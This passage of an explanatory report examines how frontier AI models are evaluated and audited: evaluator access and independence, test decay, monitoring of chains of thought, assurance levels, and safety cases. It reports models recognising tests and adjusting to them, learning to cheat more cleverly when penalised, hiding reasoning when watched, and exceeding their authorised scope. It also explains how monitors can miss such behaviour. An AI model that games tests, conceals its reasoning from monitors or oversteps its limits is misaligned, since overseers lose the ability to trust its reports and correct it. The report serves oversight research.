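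Daniel Kokotajlo blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. No such law existed at the time of NPR's report, although the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluation for large developers.

Evaluators also see only what a company lets them see. The *Hindustan Times* editorial notes that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack struggled to get the full dataset and could not query the model involved. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Trump administration later lifted a block on giving American models to the UK's AI Security Institute, as TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports. In Cybernews'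 *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*, the Oxford researcher Brianna Rosen says that governments know little about unreleased models and lack the technical staff to oversee them.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warned in 2025 that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that METR has since raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than five times its contributions for all of 2024, though it still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing. It has acknowledged that this and its work with unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them.

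Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to embed staff who will test Anthropic's safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic wrote on its blog that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor may lose its business after an unfavourable report.

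More than 100 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September that tries to set terms for such arrangements. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Several evaluation organisations with different expertise work at each company, and they may publish their disagreements.
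- Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, subject only to limited, temporary redactions.
- Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding is secure in that event.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

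The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the Princeton study of agents' reliability. Many others run organisations that would do the evaluating, so they have a stake in the demand, but they also know from experience what evaluators lack. The signatories want embedded evaluators to complement wider access for independent researchers, not to replace it.

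Under the letter's independence condition, evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company, but Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. This arrangement fails the condition unless that business is insignificant. The letter does not forbid a company from paying its evaluator, as long as the payment does not depend on the findings.

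The letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. In the autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had led the paper on monitoring chains of thought. They told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. The letter asks for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but evaluators will learn little from these if staff fear for their jobs.

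Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who is mapping ties between AI companies, charities and research groups, doubts that evaluators are independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluation organisations, with staff moving between all three. His example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures". Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also notes attacks on evaluators over ties to effective altruism.

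His map shows ties but doesn't show that they changed a result, and he says his point concerns structure and public trust more than anyone's conduct. The ties could also bias evaluators in opposite directions, since a donor who owns shares in an AI company may prefer reassuring findings, while a donor who fears a catastrophe may prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman also has a view on this, as he considers predictions that AI will destroy humanity to be crank claims. The best check would be to compare the verdicts of evaluators with and without such ties on the same model. The letter's demand for several evaluators per company could make this possible if some of them come from outside the network he describes.

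### Measures that the measured can shape

If an independent evaluator with full access publishes an excellent test, developers will try to do well on it. Gasser and colleagues argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that this makes every measure of AI unstable. They build on the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a measure loses its value once people aim for it. In 2015, American regulators learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and altered the car's performance during it. Gasser and colleagues point out that an AI model may learn such a trick in training without anyone designing it.

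An invented example shows how a test can mislead buyers as it becomes less effective. Vendors offer the airline 100 refund agents, 30 of which are unreliable. A test fails 70% of the unreliable agents and, by mistake, 10% of the reliable ones. It passes 63 reliable agents and 9 unreliable ones, so one in eight of the agents that pass is unreliable. Vendors then learn what the test contains, and it now catches only 20% of the unreliable agents. The number that pass rises from 72 to 87, which looks like progress, but the agents are no better than before, and 24 of the 87, more than one in four, are unreliable.

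A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, so Gasser and colleagues overstate the adaptation when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way. The learning takes place between versions, when developers train on similar tasks or pick the version with the best score. Within a single test, a model can only recognise the situation and act accordingly. A tester who writes fresh cases, keeps them private and uses them once can therefore avoid much of the decay, but the model may still recognise the test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

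Training against a measure can also make it unreliable. Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training models on human feedback, used to lead safety work at the US government's AI testing centre and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He concludes that nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed fixes. If he is right, a developer that uses its cheating detector in training may end up with a model that the detector no longer catches.

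Gasser and colleagues want institutions to keep measuring but to monitor their tests for signs of decay, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, test material in training data, and scores that rise without gains in use. The airline can check only the last of these on its own, by comparing the vendor's scores with its record of wrong refunds. Many operators will lack such a record, because monitoring after release is much less developed than testing before it, according to a March 2026 NIST report that Gasser and colleagues cite.

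They also propose using several measures that constrain each other, and giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date unless someone revalidates it. For hiring software, they suggest separate scores for accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability across different sets of applicants. It would then be easier to notice when a developer improves one score while worsening another. One drawback of expiry dates is that a new test makes this year's agent hard to compare with last year's. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running both tests on the same agents before retiring the old one.

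### How long present oversight will last

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the fourth doubt by interviewing 25 experts from AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities, reviewing the literature and doing its own analysis. It divides what overseers can examine into four "surfaces": a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the world and its communication with other AI systems. AISI found that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems, but it identified more than twenty ways they could degrade and concluded that newer methods are not yet mature enough to compensate.

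Both findings depend on properties that developers did not guarantee. Today's models reason in text, represent things internally in ways people can partly interpret, and have limited ability to game tests. The institute reports that this last limit is already weakening, as models increasingly recognise tests and adjust to them. "Largely work" is a summary of expert opinion, not a detection rate. OpenAI's experiments with monitors showed that how well oversight works already depends on what the monitors can see.

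The experts disagreed about four matters:

- whether models will come to reason inside their internal state instead of in readable text, as some architectures would allow
- whether it is enough to monitor a model's actions and to block, roll back or resample suspicious ones
- whether honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence
- whether a model that developers have trained to be honest or transparent will stay that way in real use

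The dispute about actions matters most to companies that use these models. If action controls are enough, the airline's payment cap and one-hour queue will protect it even if nobody can read the agent's reasoning. But these controls work best where an agent can cause harm in only a few known ways, such as through a payment tool. They are harder to design for an agent that browses the web and writes its own software.

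Suppose one monitor reads the refund agent's actions and catches 60% of bad refunds, and another reads its chain of thought and catches 80%. If their mistakes are independent, 8% of bad refunds get past both. If the chain of thought then becomes uninformative, 40% get through. Alerts about bad refunds meanwhile fall by about a third, and the airline may conclude that its agent has improved. AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight relies on. It recommends measuring these properties and acting now to preserve the channels that work.

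Christiano's pessimism is compatible with AISI's finding. He doubts that anyone can train a model so that it reliably won't cheat, while AISI judges whether people can currently notice when one does. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, declined in the autumn of 2026 to sign a letter from researchers in 34 countries that asked for a new body to set safety standards and keep a register of serious incidents. According to TVN24, he thinks the recent incidents came mostly from engineering errors and not from an existential threat. If so, ordinary engineering checks could prevent many of them, since an engineer doesn't need to understand a model to verify that its test environment has no route to the internet.

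### What an auditor would have to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors use non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, much as accountants verify financial statements. The audits would cover harm from a model's unreliable performance as well as misuse, theft and social effects such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside the company even if it is never released. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they would probably benefit if the proposal were adopted.

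The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and company-wide risks, with less reliance on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
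| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

For example, a developer might claim to monitor every coding session its agents run internally. An auditor at the lowest level might plant bad behaviour in a few sessions to see whether the monitor flags it, but would accept the developer's word that the monitor is always on. At the second level, the auditor might interview the staff who handle alerts and draw sessions at random from the developer's log. If 5% of the logged sessions had escaped the monitor, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

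That sample is useless if the developer leaves sessions out of the log. To go further, the auditor would need to check the log itself, perhaps by comparing it with records of how much computing the company used. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to information including compute allocation, model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. At the highest level, the auditor would have to consider that the company might have falsified the computing records too. Nobody can yet do this for a frontier developer, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to make it possible.

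Audits deal most directly with two of the four doubts, access and independence. The paper calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that audits the auditors. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of checking the company's, which would make the measures harder to game.

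Audits do less about the evaluation gap. An auditor can establish that a developer ran its tests honestly, but the tests may still predict little about how a model handles refunds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether the developer's own tests support its conclusions, from robustness assessments, which examine the same claims with different methods. Only a robustness assessment could reveal that the developer picked the wrong kind of test.

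Like test results, audit findings go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. If a vendor's audit listed the September version of a model as an assumption, the airline would know that the audit does not cover the October version. If models stop reasoning in readable text, auditors will lose that evidence too, however much access they have.

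California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California's governor signed two bills in September, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would use similar organisations nationally. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that developers are discussing a standards body of their own, which would test models before release.

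The verification scheme comes from Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the federal bill. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* compares the scheme with financial auditing, which became credible over decades, usually in response to failures and crises. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become dependent on developers for revenue and start approving everything. A licence that the government can withdraw would discourage this. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that insurers can hardly price catastrophic AI risks without a trusted outside assessment. Insurers would also have an unusually good reason to want accurate audits, since they would pay for the mistakes.

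### Counting the cases a test has covered

Chip designers face a version of the evaluation gap because they cannot test every possible input to a modern processor. They usually rely on coverage-driven verification, in which engineers list the situations that matter, including combinations of them, and software generates random tests within set limits. The engineers record which situations the tests have reached and direct further tests at the rest. Engineers testing automated vehicles use the same approach, with situations defined by features such as speed, weather and the movements of other road users.

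For the refund agent, the list might include four types of ticket, six reasons for a claim, three payment methods, five languages, two versions of the fare rules and three states of the payment tool (working, slow or down). These make 2,160 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen cases can include every possible pair of values, such as a voucher payment while the tool is down. Running every combination once would take about two days at the 1,000 trials a day assumed earlier.

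The method finds failures that random sampling would probably miss. If a combination makes up one in 10,000 real requests, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including it. The list also lets outsiders see what a test leaves out. An auditor can notice that it contains no claims on behalf of dead passengers, which is much harder to spot among 3,000 randomly chosen requests.

Testing every combination once does not establish how reliable the agent is, because an agent that often fails in a combination can still succeed there once. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% in every combination, with 95% confidence for each, takes 59 runs without a failure per combination, or 127,440 in total. To estimate an overall rate, the airline must then weight the results by how often each combination occurs.

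Chip designers can also compare a chip's output with a reference model that computes the right answer, whereas the airline needs someone to decide whether a passenger's letter describes a medical emergency. The list contains only features that a person thought of, and a language model may respond to a turn of phrase that no engineer would consider relevant. Coverage therefore reduces the first doubt without removing it. It also makes gaming somewhat harder, because a vendor can't memorise tests that software generates afresh, but it doesn't stop an agent from recognising the generated requests as artificial.

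### Safety cases and earned authority

A safety case could combine these kinds of evidence. The airline's main claim might be that its agent will not cause large losses, supported by four smaller claims: the payment tool blocks any refund above the fare, the agent rarely pays the wrong person, the monitor detects unusual runs of payments, and clerks can cancel a payment within an hour. The airline could prove the claim about the tool, test the agent and the monitor, and run drills with the clerks.

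Setting out the argument this way shows where each doubt applies. The evaluation gap casts doubt on the claim about paying the wrong person but not on the proof about the tool, and a loss of readable reasoning could make the monitor less reliable. It also prevents false confidence. If the main claim needs all four smaller ones and the airline has 95% confidence in each, its confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%.

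A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to make it persuasive, so an auditor has to look for missing claims, such as one about what happens if a passenger tricks the refund agent into changing the stored fare. Safety cases therefore depend on solving the problems of auditor access and payment. They also need a plan for changes to the system. Gasser and colleagues praise the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI, under which companies state in advance which changes they will make to a device and how they will validate them. A refund agent's safety case could similarly list which changes require a new test.

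The airline can also ask for more evidence as it gives the agent more authority. The agent might start by drafting refunds for a clerk to approve. After 2,995 drafts without an overpayment, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the overpayment rate is below one in 1,000, and let the agent pay refunds of up to $100 by itself. At 1,000 refunds a day, it should lose no more than about $100 a day on average. Raising the cap to $2,000 without raising the possible loss would require an overpayment rate below one in 20,000, which would take about 60,000 cases without an overpayment to show.

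These cases come from real passengers, which narrows the evaluation gap considerably. But processing 60,000 refunds takes 60 days, which is longer than a version lasts if the developer updates the model every month. The clerks who check the drafts also miss some errors. If they catch only 44% of overpayments, the share of planted errors that experts caught in *EduPanel*, the first step needs about 6,800 clean drafts instead of 2,995.

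Letting the agent pay refunds instead of only drafting them also changes the test conditions, because an agent that knows a clerk will check its drafts may behave differently once nobody does. This is a small-scale version of Selsam's worry. The airline can guard against it by continuing to check a random sample of refunds after each step, without telling the agent which ones, and by lowering the cap again if the error rate rises.

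### Holding a model back

Unreliability is easier to verify than reliability, and OpenAI appears to have acted on evidence of it. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Releasing it would presumably have made money, so the decision is some evidence that internal testing can outweigh commercial pressure.

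OpenAI had treated uncertainty about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, differently. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. She says the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Her account is second-hand, and she argues for slowing AI development. OpenAI also published test results that favoured Astra over its predecessor.

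If both accounts are right, the two decisions fit a single rule of releasing a model unless tests show that it fails. Under that rule, weaker tests lead to more releases, as they did for the airline's vendors. The opposite rule, to release a model only when evidence shows it is reliable enough for its use, would make weak tests a reason to wait. It would also hold back some good models, and a company that adopted it alone would lose customers to rivals that had not. Rodriguez notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

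Outsiders can't tell how close the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was without knowing how often the model exceeded its authority, in what kinds of task, and what rate OpenAI would have accepted. An embedded evaluator with the access that the open letter demands could publish those facts, and outsiders could then compare the next model's results with them.
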